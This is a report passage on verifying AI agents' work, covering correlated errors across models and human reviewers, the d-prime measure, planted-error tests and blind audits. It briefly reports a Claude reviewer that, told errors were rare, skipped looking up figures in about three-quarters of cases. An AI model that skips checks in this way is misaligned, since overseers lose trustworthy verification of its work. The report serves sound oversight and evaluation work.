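In Jurayj's tax study, o3 got 15 of the 100 cases wrong on a single attempt. When the researchers accepted an answer only if two attempts by the same model agreed, nine wrong answers still passed. If the two attempts had failed independently at the single-attempt rate, both would have been wrong in only about two cases.

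Using several different models catches fewer errors than it would if their mistakes were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%).

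On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so their disagreements could still show a person where to look. Similarly, the best single AI reviewer in Litvak's test caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, while all the reviewers together caught 93. But combining their flags also combines their false alarms, which the study didn't measure. And if all the models consistently make the same error, there is no contradiction to detect, according to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026).

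*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* gives the example of a reviewer and a second model that rely on the same incorrect reference material. If the legal agent, the citation checker and the lawyer all read California's outdated 2005 text, their answers can agree and still be out of date. Suppose eight of the ten errors that passed the automatic check came from such a source. A reviewer who used only that source could catch at most the other two, so at least eight would remain, rather than the four the simple model predicts.

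Two checks can miss the same error if they rely on the same display. If a summary leaves out an exception, neither an AI judge nor a lawyer can find it by reading only the summary. A display can also pass one check's mistake on to the next, for example if a green tick from the software persuades the lawyer not to open the case. Checks are more independent if one starts from the original documents and another from the agent's draft, and if the reviewer decides before seeing the software's result.

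### Measuring what reviewers catch

A deployer can estimate *d* with planted errors, provided that experts have verified the rest of the work. The test should also record how often reviewers wrongly flag correct items. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* recommends a measure that takes account of both:

*d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct items wrongly flagged)*

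Here *z* converts each percentage to a position on the standard bell curve. *d′* measures how well a reviewer can tell errors from correct work, and is different from the detection rate *d*. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct items has a *d′* of about 1.9. One who catches 75% but wrongly flags 30% has a *d′* of about 1.2, because they catch more errors mainly by flagging more of everything. With 100 errors and 100 correct items, the standard error is about 0.25, so small differences between reviewers mean little.

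Testing the same people with and without the automatic check shows how much the check adds. The deployer should also test the check alone from time to time on new cases from current work, because it could become less reliable on them while still appearing to run normally.

The AI checks and the human reviewers may miss the same errors, so the deployer can test them together by sending planted errors through the whole process. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes counting the share that gets past both. If eight of 100 planted errors get through, the process catches about 92%, and this estimate doesn't assume that the checks fail independently.

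The result depends on which errors the deployer plants and how many. In the *EduPanel* study, experts caught 29% of the smallest planted errors and 55% of the largest. How often errors occur also affects AI reviewers. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a Claude model that could check drafts by looking up figures in company accounts. When the researchers told it that only 2% of drafts contained an error, it looked up nothing in about three-quarters of cases. Tests with unrealistically many errors could therefore overstate how well both AI and human reviewers perform.

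Planted errors also can't measure mistakes that nobody thought to plant. For those, the deployer needs blind audits, in which an independent expert checks a random sample of approved work against the original sources without seeing the trace, the automatic verdicts or the first reviewer's notes.

Suppose reviewers correct 30 errors in 1,000 claims, and an auditor then finds four errors in a random sample of 200 of the 970 claims they approved. That 2% error rate suggests that about 19 errors remain among the 970. The reviewers' estimated detection rate is 30 / (30 + 19), or about 61%, but with so few errors in the sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 85%. Larger audits give firmer results. If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors, the deployer can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of such claims are wrong, assuming the auditor misses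 nothing.

An auditor who checks only a memo's individual claims can't find an exception that the memo never mentions. For some of the sampled memos, the auditor should therefore read the client's question and facts and list the issues the answer needs to cover before opening the memo.
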